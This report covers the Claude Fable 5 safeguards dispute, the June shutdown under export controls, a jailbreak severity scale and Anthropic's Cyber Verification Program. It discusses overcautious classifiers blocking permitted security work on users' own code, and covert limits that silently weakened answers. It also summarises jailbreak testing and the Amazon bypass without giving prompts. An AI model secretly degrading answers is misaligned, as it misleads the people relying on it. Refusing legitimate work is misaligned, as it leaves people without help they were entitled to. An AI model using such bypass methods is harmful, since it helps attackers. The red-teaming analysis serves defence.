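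Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected the reactions, some from people who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

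Anthropic apologized the day after the release and replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could make a hidden safeguard narrower and ship it quickly with very few false positives.

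Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible version. But the hidden version made each mistake worse, because a researcher might have trusted a weakened answer and built on it. It also left users unable to check the 0.03 percent estimate. Hidden rerouting had caused similar trouble for OpenAI in February, though GPT-5.3-Codex users could find the substitute model's name in their logs.

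### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak reaches only material within the safety margin, which is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous task, such as writing an exploit for a particular flaw. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks and worries Anthropic most, because the attacker does not need a new jailbreak for each task.

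At launch, Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to find that it could detect the attackers before they did much damage. The system card describes several attempts to break the safeguards before release:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions about attacks; later, sometimes several steps of an attack, but not reliable completion of long tasks |
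| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak, plus other tests | One exploit for Firefox and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5 percent of short tasks, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 |

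The public bounty is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Anthropic put it at roughly 1,000 hours of work, but participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable itself. They also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. The private bounty used Fable but was much smaller.

The British result is less reassuring because the institute needed only hours to get answers about finding and exploiting flaws. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak when Anthropic released the model, but the institute had made progress toward one and was still extending its jailbreak. It cautioned that its testing time was too short, and its methods too new in this setting, to measure how strong the safeguards were.

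### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards within two days of its release. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud, so it had reasons to want the model to succeed. It nevertheless took the finding to the government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and Anthropic's own accounts give most of this sequence:

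| Date (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its report |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control order |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
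| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable returns worldwide |

At least five other companies, which Axios did not name, called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and had heard no objection. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and then imposed the order.

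The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any country or giving access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply. Lutnick cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he did not explain why these two models needed to be controlled.

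The order also covered foreigners in the United States. Under US export law, showing them controlled technology can count as an export to their home countries, known as a deemed export. Anthropic therefore had to cut off some of its employees as well as customers in allied countries.

### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The information it normally held, such as network addresses, was not enough, because the order also barred access for foreigners inside the United States, such as a German engineer in Texas. In April, Anthropic had started asking Claude users for ID, but only in a small number of cases.

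Passports alone would not have shown Anthropic which users counted as foreign persons. US export rules generally do not treat lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so an Indian citizen with a green card could have qualified for access, but one on a temporary work visa would not have. Anthropic would have needed immigration documents from many users and staff to examine them. A US passport would have been simpler to check, but many Americans don't have one, and a driver's license does not prove citizenship.

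Business customers made the problem worse, because developers and cloud companies often held the only records of who was using Claude. Getting all these companies to sort their users by nationality would have taken Anthropic more than one evening. A company that guessed wrong about a single user might have broken the law.

Mythos 5 was easier to restore than Fable 5 because it had few customers and Anthropic already knew them, so the government could approve a list of organizations. Cyber Security News reported that it did so two weeks later, after judging that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. There was no such list for Fable's users. Anthropic might have restored Fable for verified Americans while it negotiated, but building the verification system would have taken time, and the government ended the controls after 18 days.

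### How serious was the bypass?

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had overreacted to a narrow jailbreak. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and had also reviewed a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

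Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on June 30. The company's first statement had not mentioned that, in one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in the jailbreak report. Every model tested could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

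Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask, and that AI models need to answer them for defenders to keep up with attackers. Moussouris is an independent expert, but Anthropic chose to consult her.

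The government has published much less. Commerce declined to comment on the letter, and officials gave their side to Axios anonymously. One said other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order. He said the law did not require them to.

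Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report added little to what attackers already had. It is weaker evidence about the method, which might have produced something more dangerous if the researchers had set harder tasks. This is the best argument for the government's caution, since the model behind Fable's classifiers was far better at writing exploits than the models Anthropic compared it with. Anthropic said the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but its June 30 account describes no test that would establish this. Anthropic or the government could use the method to ask Fable for exploits that Mythos 5 can write and Opus 4.8 cannot. If Fable still failed to produce them, it would be fair to call the jailbreak minor.

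The bypass also looks slightly more serious under Anthropic's own categories than in its statements. The company described everything in Amazon's report as "routine defensive cybersecurity work", but it classifies exploit writing as high-risk dual use and wants Fable to block it. Anthropic also wrote that all jailbreaks of Fable reported so far were minor. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the UK AI Security Institute got answers about exploitation, unless weaker models could also have given those answers.

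None of this makes a worldwide shutdown an obvious remedy. Anthropic warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company did not object to the government having the power to recall models, but it wanted Congress to define the process in law, with clear technical standards. It complained that this order had come without any such standards.

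### What changed before Fable returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier for the behavior in Amazon's report and said it blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It said Fable might still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic said the researchers agreed both were extraordinarily strong.

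A 99 percent block rate is less protection than it sounds against someone who can keep trying. If exactly 1 percent of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

99 blocked requests would stand out in the account's 30-day logs, and Anthropic could ban the user before a request got through. The figure also applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and an attacker could look for another.

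Anthropic said that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and these then went to Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the classifier added little safety, because weaker models would also do what it now blocked. It probably did more to reassure the government than to stop attackers.

Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw. DW adds that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them. In its announcement, Anthropic offered designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff and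 computing power for joint research.

Lutnick justified the reversal by citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is when a product reaches someone the government wants to keep from having it. Fortune reported that he also wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Neither remark shows how much the new classifier mattered to officials compared with the promises.

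Commerce reserved the right to require a license again if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. This gives Anthropic some reason to keep its voluntary promises, since it now knows that the government can take its best model off the market in an afternoon. But the company cannot be sure what would trigger another order, because "circumstances" could include a jailbreak, a political dispute or a rival's release.

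One person familiar with the events told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that models at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order describing government access before release as voluntary. Within two weeks of the Fable shutdown, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

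Isaac Harris runs the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and national security. He saw a gap in the new process and asked how the administration would deal with equally dangerous Chinese models that have fewer safeguards. An order like the one Anthropic received would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### A proposed severity scale

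Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was, and they had no common way to measure its severity. Anthropic responded by drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

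A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | It speeds up experts as well as beginners |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | It works on the first or second try |
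| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Someone has already published it |

Reviewers add the four scores to get an initial level. The highest totals fall into CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the provider had no quick way to stop the jailbreak.

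In a hypothetical report, a tester finds a technique that makes a model find security flaws in home routers and write exploits for them. The technique works the first time on every kind of attack the tester tries, and someone has already posted it on a public forum. But free tools can find all the same flaws and write the same exploits. The report would score high for breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, but it would be rated CJS-0 because its capability gain is zero.

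The rating would change if no other tool could produce these results and they would save expert attackers weeks of work, with severe consequences. The capability gain would then rise from zero to the maximum of 4, and because the technique also scores highly on everything else, the report would be rated CJS-4. The provider should then start deploying defenses as soon as it has confirmed the severity. If the tester had told only the provider, discoverability would have been lower, and the total might have fallen below the critical range.

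Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

The scale is useful because people who use it have to specify what they disagree about. A government official worried about breadth and a company pointing to low capability gain could see that they were arguing about different things. But the capability score depends on which other tools the reviewer tries and how hard the reviewer tries to make them work. Anthropic did the comparison with other tools itself for the Amazon report, and its results would put the jailbreak at or near CJS-0. Anthropic also helped write the scale, and the scale's most important criterion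 supports the company's side of the June dispute. That doesn't make the criterion wrong, but an outside laboratory should do the comparison when a provider is defending its own model.

A severity score also doesn't determine what a government should do. Anthropic described the scale as an early draft, and Commerce has not promised to leave a model alone if its jailbreaks score below a certain level.

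### Bug bounties and safe harbor

Providers need people to attack their safeguards so that testers find jailbreaks before criminals use them. Before Fable's release, Anthropic ran its bug bounty with Gray Swan, a company that organizes such competitions. It later turned the private competition into hourly paid work, partly because successful jailbreaks were so hard to find that participants might have given up.

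When Fable returned, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems to companies, where anyone who finds a possible cyber jailbreak in Fable can submit it for review. Anthropic was also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. The program gives researchers an alternative to posting their findings on social media or taking them to the White House. Neither Anthropic's June 30 announcement nor its later post on the scale mentions protection from bans or lawsuits, so testers would need to check the program's own rules for that before starting.

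Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, publicly claimed to have broken Fable's safeguards, but the claim is disputed. Anthropic did not discuss it in its June 30 post. Such claims are hard for outsiders to judge. A screenshot can leave out the notice that Opus 4.8 wrote the answer, an exploit that looks dangerous may not work, and a genuine answer to one question would not establish a universal jailbreak. A private report would let Anthropic repeat the test without giving attackers the technique, but outsiders would then have to trust the company's verdict.

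Another problem for good-faith testers is that their work looks like an attack. Anthropic lists red teaming and bug bounties as high-risk dual-use work, so a researcher testing Fable from an ordinary account will trigger the classifiers repeatedly. If Anthropic bans the account, the researcher can lose unrelated work and the ability to check whether a fix worked.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbor, an AI company would promise not to sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. Under an account safe harbor, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for that work. The second promise matters because a company can end someone's research by banning them, without going to court. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not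 to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law, but this doesn't stop companies from suing them or closing their accounts.

Criminals could pose as researchers to get the same protection. Longpre and his coauthors suggested that companies could let independent bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Advance approval would work better for Fable because the provider could tell its reviewers which accounts to expect attacks from. The provider could still require testers to attack only systems they have permission to attack and to report dangerous findings privately. Researchers without a university or an employer would need another route to approval, or the protection would miss many of the people who find jailbreaks.

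## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, access by application

Security professionals whose work keeps triggering Claude's classifiers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP). If Anthropic approves them, its classifiers block less of their security work. Since October 6, 2026, approved applicants have also been able to use the Mythos models, which Anthropic had previously given only to organizations in Project Glasswing. The program now has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, and the US government takes part in reviews for the highest.

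### From one level to three

Anthropic started the program with a single level of access in April, when it released Claude Opus 4.7. According to an earlier Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, approval could unlock high-risk dual-use work but not prohibited uses.

On September 2, Anthropic emailed the company Fintable an approval titled *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The approval covered one customer account and only the uses Fintable had described. Anthropic would no longer block "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" by default, but it would still block work on command-and-control servers, which intruders use to direct the computers they have hacked. Professional red teams also use these servers, so the approval did not cover all of their normal work.

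Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced the single level with three and merged the program with Glasswing. Anthropic wrote that its generally available models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work", and that it was still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. The table gives the rules from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, as of early December.

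| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and validating flaws | Defense work plus authorized penetration testing, simulated attacks, and writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems, and research into the most severe techniques |
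| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Plans | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team, Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API |
| User limit | None by default; an individual's access covers only that person | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. A bug hunter on a paid individual plan can now use a Mythos model after an ID check, though the Defense classifiers still limit what the model will do.

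Anthropic tested how much each tier unlocks by giving Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results:

| Access | Attempts the safeguards blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
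| Defense | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

With Red Team Access, Opus 5.5 completed 68 percent of the attempts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6 percent success rate for the model without safeguards, so the Red Team tier removed practically every obstacle on these tasks. Defense Access removed few obstacles, as Anthropic intended, because a hospital's security staff can analyze malware without having Claude carry out a whole attack.

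A model's name is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent on the same benchmark, less than Opus 5.5 scored without safeguards. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent. An attacker would have gained at least as much from getting the classifiers on Opus 5.5 loosened as from getting access to Mythos 5.1.

### Three applications

Applicants start in Anthropic's Verification Portal, where they choose whether to verify as an individual or a business. They cannot edit or cancel an application after submitting it. An owner or administrator of an organization's account submits one application for the organization. Approval does not carry over to the organization's other accounts, and Anthropic counts a company's Claude account and its developer account as two organizations.

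Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must also link their cloud account, which includes a setup step to prove they administer it. Linking lets Anthropic identify who is behind an account it might otherwise know only through the cloud company.

#### An independent bug hunter

A bug hunter who works alone, looking for flaws in companies' software for rewards, applies for Defense Access as an individual and needs a paid plan. Anthropic asks for a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie, as it does with flagged Claude users. The hunter also describes their work and declares that they use multi-factor authentication (MFA), meaning a second proof of identity at login, and replace their API keys at least every seven days.

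Anthropic does not require a certificate or a minimum number of reported flaws for this tier. It recommends evidence it can check independently, such as a public bug bounty profile. A LinkedIn page or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, described going through the process in September, under the old rules. A classifier had interrupted his work with Opus 5.5, although he had not been planning anything offensive. He showed his ID, filled out a form about his work, and pointed to his blog and public profiles as evidence. Anthropic's Safeguards team then reviewed the application. He approved of the restriction, and wrote that he would have been more worried if it did not exist.

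Bug hunters may still find the new tier too narrow. It covers validating a flaw, but Anthropic puts exploit development in the Red Team tier, which individuals cannot get. Companies that pay for bug reports often want proof that an attacker could use the flaw, and the help page does not explain where validation ends and exploit development begins. When van de Meer applied, the program had a single level, which included basic penetration testing. Someone in his position who applies today gets stronger models but permission for fewer kinds of work. Earlier members keep their old settings on the older models.

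#### A small testing firm

A firm that sells penetration tests would apply for Red Team Access as a business, from a Claude Enterprise or developer account. It gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying verifies their own identity. The firm then needs one of the following in its own name:

- authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws
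- full membership in FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams
- a recent credit in CVE for finding a flaw
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST

A firm with none of these can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its testing services and employs at least two testers with certifications in offensive security. It must also supply a client reference, a redacted contract or a redacted test report from the past 12 months.

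A criminal who set up a fake company to meet these requirements would have to wait a year or find a credential elsewhere. The CVE credit is probably the weakest evidence of legitimacy, since skilled criminals can find flaws too.

Red Team applicants must declare that they use phishing-resistant MFA, replace API keys weekly, use accounts on the company's own domain, control the devices their testers work on, restrict outgoing network connections and run background checks on staff. A five-person firm may find these requirements harder to meet than the requirement to provide evidence of its work.

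If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic grants it that access while reviewing the rest of the application. A firm that fails the Red Team review keeps Defense Access and can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. In the meantime, it would have trouble using Claude for its main business, because the safeguards often stopped attacks in the Defense test.

#### An in-house red team

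If a bank wants Red Team Access for employees who test its systems by attacking them, Anthropic first asks for proof that the bank has a serious security program. The proof can be the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report from an auditor, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year.

The bank gives the team's name, leader and approximate size. It confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also shows that the team does this work, through certifications, published research or a redacted internal report. Operators of critical infrastructure also need to show their listing in a sector registry. The security controls are the same as for a testing firm. If the bank hires outside testers, their firm must submit its own application.

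The bank confirms only that it has a procedure for approving tests. Anthropic does not ask to see permission for each test, so it still relies on the customer's honesty and its own monitoring.

#### Why Anthropic may say no

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that Anthropic may turn an organization away if it cannot confirm the organization's identity or if the organization's main business is not defense. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force the organization to hand over its access, a concern that also led it to ban Chinese-owned companies. It is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capability on.

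Applying these criteria takes judgment, so applicants can't be sure in advance whether they will qualify. Anthropic could accept one firm and refuse a similar one, and the refused firm might not find out why. It could also lose business as a result. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that access to models had become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure, which gives the companies that grant it considerable power over the industry.

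### The US government's part in Specialized Access

Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government". CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* also reports that Anthropic and the government vet each member together. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most such operators to need only Defense Access.

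Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for the models they already use. Some of them get the loosest safeguards because Anthropic invited them earlier, whether or not they test power grids or flight systems.

In its help pages, Anthropic does not name the agency that takes part or explain what criteria the agency uses, whether it can veto an applicant, or what information about applicants Anthropic shares with it. These omissions matter most outside the United States. A European grid operator that wants Specialized Access has to satisfy a foreign government as well as a foreign company, and Anthropic gives no target date for an answer. European governments complained about a similar dependence when they sought access to Mythos Preview.

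One reason to involve the government is that intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service controls an applicant, which Anthropic would struggle to discover from certificates and company records. Another is that the White House opposed an expansion of Glasswing in April, and agreeing on members in advance may prevent another dispute. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, both in the US and abroad.

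### Control after approval

For many organizations, approval takes effect only after an administrator turns the access on. Enterprise customers assign the access to a custom role and then to groups of employees. Developers assign it to a workspace, a separate area of their account, and add the people who need it. They cannot use the default workspace, which helps keep ordinary software and customer traffic away from the looser safeguards.

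On Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, including employees who never do security work. Anthropic has checked the company and the person who applied, and the company is responsible for the other users.

Red Team and Specialized customers can add only people from the team named in the application. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* warns that exceeding a user limit cuts off all the assigned workspaces until the organization is back under it. Every administrator counts toward the limit. Under a limit of 75, a firm with 74 testers and two administrators who aren't testers would be one user over, and its whole team would lose access until someone removed a user.

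#### Short-lived keys

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks. If the key had expired after seven days, they would have lost access sooner, unless they could steal its replacement.

From December 15, 2026, Defense customers can no longer use static or long-lived API keys and must use phishing-resistant MFA. In Anthropic's developer console, the two higher tiers already require customers to turn off API keys.

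Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation as a replacement. The customer's login system issues a signed statement identifying the program requesting access to Claude. Anthropic checks the statement against rules the customer has set, then returns an access token. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains that these tokens expire in minutes, so a thief who copies one has little time to use it. But an intruder who controls the customer's computers could keep requesting new ones.

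Anthropic can enforce some of these rules automatically by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. Other rules are harder to check. For example, Anthropic's software cannot confirm a firm's claim that it runs background checks on its testers.

#### Data retention

Anthropic requires members of the program to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, it keeps the data for 30 days by default. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, described the exchange as closer surveillance in return for Claude without its filters.

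Security teams have unusually good reason to dislike this, because their conversations may describe unpatched flaws in their own products, and anyone who obtained the records could use them to attack those products. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) advised German companies to involve the people responsible for data protection in this decision rather than leave it to the security team alone.

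Organizations that already have permission to use Fable or Mythos models with zero data retention are exempt. They can use every model in the program on the same terms, but only for internal work. Van de Meer found that Anthropic excluded all organizations with zero data retention from the old program.

Anthropic has promised another option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Eligible customers would store prompts and answers on cloud systems they control, and Anthropic's automated monitoring would run on the data there. Anthropic had expected to offer it in the fall, but in early December the help page still described it as forthcoming. The delay affects Amazon Bedrock customers most. Because Bedrock does not let people at Anthropic review automated flags, only customers with a retention exemption can currently join the program through it.

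#### Losing access

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The September email gave activity outside the approved uses as a reason, so a tester who starts a new kind of project could lose some or all access without doing anything illegal. The help page explains how to reapply after a rejection but does not describe an appeal for members who lose access.

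### Working for clients

Approval normally covers only internal use, meaning work on the organization's own code, products and systems. Independent bug bounty research also counts as internal if the researcher is not doing it for a client. A testing firm does most of its work for clients, so after getting Red Team Access it must apply separately for each service it sells.

| Offering | What the client can do | Status in early December 2026 |
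|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Open |
| Constrained product | Use a tool built on Claude, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Use any other customer-facing tool, such as one that lets the client prompt the model | Not yet available |

In October, only applications for managed services were open. Anthropic aims to review these in about a week. The applying firm describes who operates the model and what clients receive, names a security contact and has a company officer sign off. A firm that serves clients without approval violates the program's terms and can be removed.

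This boundary determines whose identity the program checks. When Anthropic approves a testing firm, it learns about the firm's registration, staff and past work, but nothing about the firm's clients. If the firm could sell a chatbot that passed prompts to Claude with Red Team safeguards, each client would get nearly the same access as the firm without being checked. People who buy Claude through "transfer stations" already get ordinary access in much the same way.

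In a managed service, a professional tester uses the model on the client's behalf. The tester can refuse a suspicious job, and the client gets a report instead of access to a model it could redirect toward another target. Anthropic had applied the same idea in August, when it let Claude Security customers use Mythos 5 without prompting it directly.

Anthropic's October rules limited managed services to systems the client owns or operates, so the firm still has to check who its client is. A criminal could pose as the owner of a small company's website, order a penetration test and receive a report on how to break in. Testing firms faced this problem long before AI and normally ask for written permission, but with Claude they can take on more jobs with the same staff, which may leave less time to check each client.

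Some coding tools and other apps built on Claude give users an enrollment link to apply directly to Anthropic for Defense or Red Team Access through that app. Anthropic then knows who the user is even though another company runs the product. This avoids leaving the checks to a reseller, but it would be impractical for a product whose customers only want an occasional scan.

### Blocks, delays and complaints

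Approved users still encounter blocks. The help page lists activities that Anthropic prohibits in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system to make it unavailable
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

Red Team users also face real-time blocks on deploying ransomware and on testing high-risk safety systems. The program does not loosen Claude's safeguards on biology or other subjects.

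Other blocks are mistakes, and Anthropic warns members to expect them. A blocked user should first check that an administrator has assigned them access, that they are in the right workspace and that the work falls within their tier. The September email gave approved users a form for reporting suspected false positives, so that Anthropic's staff could review the specific block.

Most of the public complaints come from people outside the program. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes a block in April after a question to Claude Code about new settings in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. In *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026), published by Tom's Hardware, the site's former writer Jarred Walton reported a block on October 31 while running checks on software he was developing.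 He switched to Opus 4.8 and continued.

The best-known complaint is ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), published on November 19. The writer, a senior product engineer, had asked Claude Code to look for simple security problems in his own product. It found one with a one-line fix before the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to waiting several business days, giving up any exemption from data retention and handing over his passport for only a chance at approval. Claude had earlier refused to help him test whether publicly available exploits worked against his services. According to KIberblick, he finished the job with GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on servers in the EU.

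Anthropic's target for Defense Access is now two days, so the wait may be shorter than he feared. His main objection holds up better, because Anthropic says its ordinary models can find flaws in a user's own source code, and he should not have needed the program for that task. KIberblick notes that the company's usage policy also permits security research on systems the user owns. The classifier could not determine that the product was his. Approving more people would reduce the effect of such mistakes, but a more accurate classifier would help the many developers who do security work only a few times a year.

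The question about public exploits is different because testing whether one works is close to what the program is meant to allow. People disagree about whether someone defending their own product should have to show ID before doing this kind of work.

Delays are worse at the higher tier. Anthropic acknowledges that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. It has not published how many people have applied, how many were approved or how long reviews take, so the complaints show that the problems exist but not how common they are.

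### What acceptance and the available data prove

Some security vendors advertise their acceptance into the program. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* presents the company's approval as "an independent read on how we operate, not a marketing badge". Elisity announced that it was the first microsegmentation vendor to disclose its participation. Microsegmentation divides a network into small zones so that an intruder cannot move around freely.

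These announcements are publicity. Approval means Anthropic accepted the applicant's identity and intended uses. Anthropic did not audit the company's products or compare them with competitors'. A customer choosing a security vendor learns more from the evidence a Red Team applicant must submit, such as an accreditation or audit report, and can ask the vendor for it.

Anthropic has more evidence that its models help defenders than that its vetting stops attackers. According to CNA, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own open-source scans found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws are rated high or critical. The partners' total comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But two days after expanding the program, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t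 yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

No published data show that the program reduces misuse. The benchmark results show that the safeguards loosen from one tier to the next, but they don't measure whether users are placed in the right tier. The results also make vetting seem more important, since a criminal who obtained Red Team Access would not have been blocked on any of those 50 attempts.

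Attackers can also avoid the program by using GLM-5.3, which an applicant Anthropic rejects can download the same day. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but they also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, as it did the frustrated engineer.

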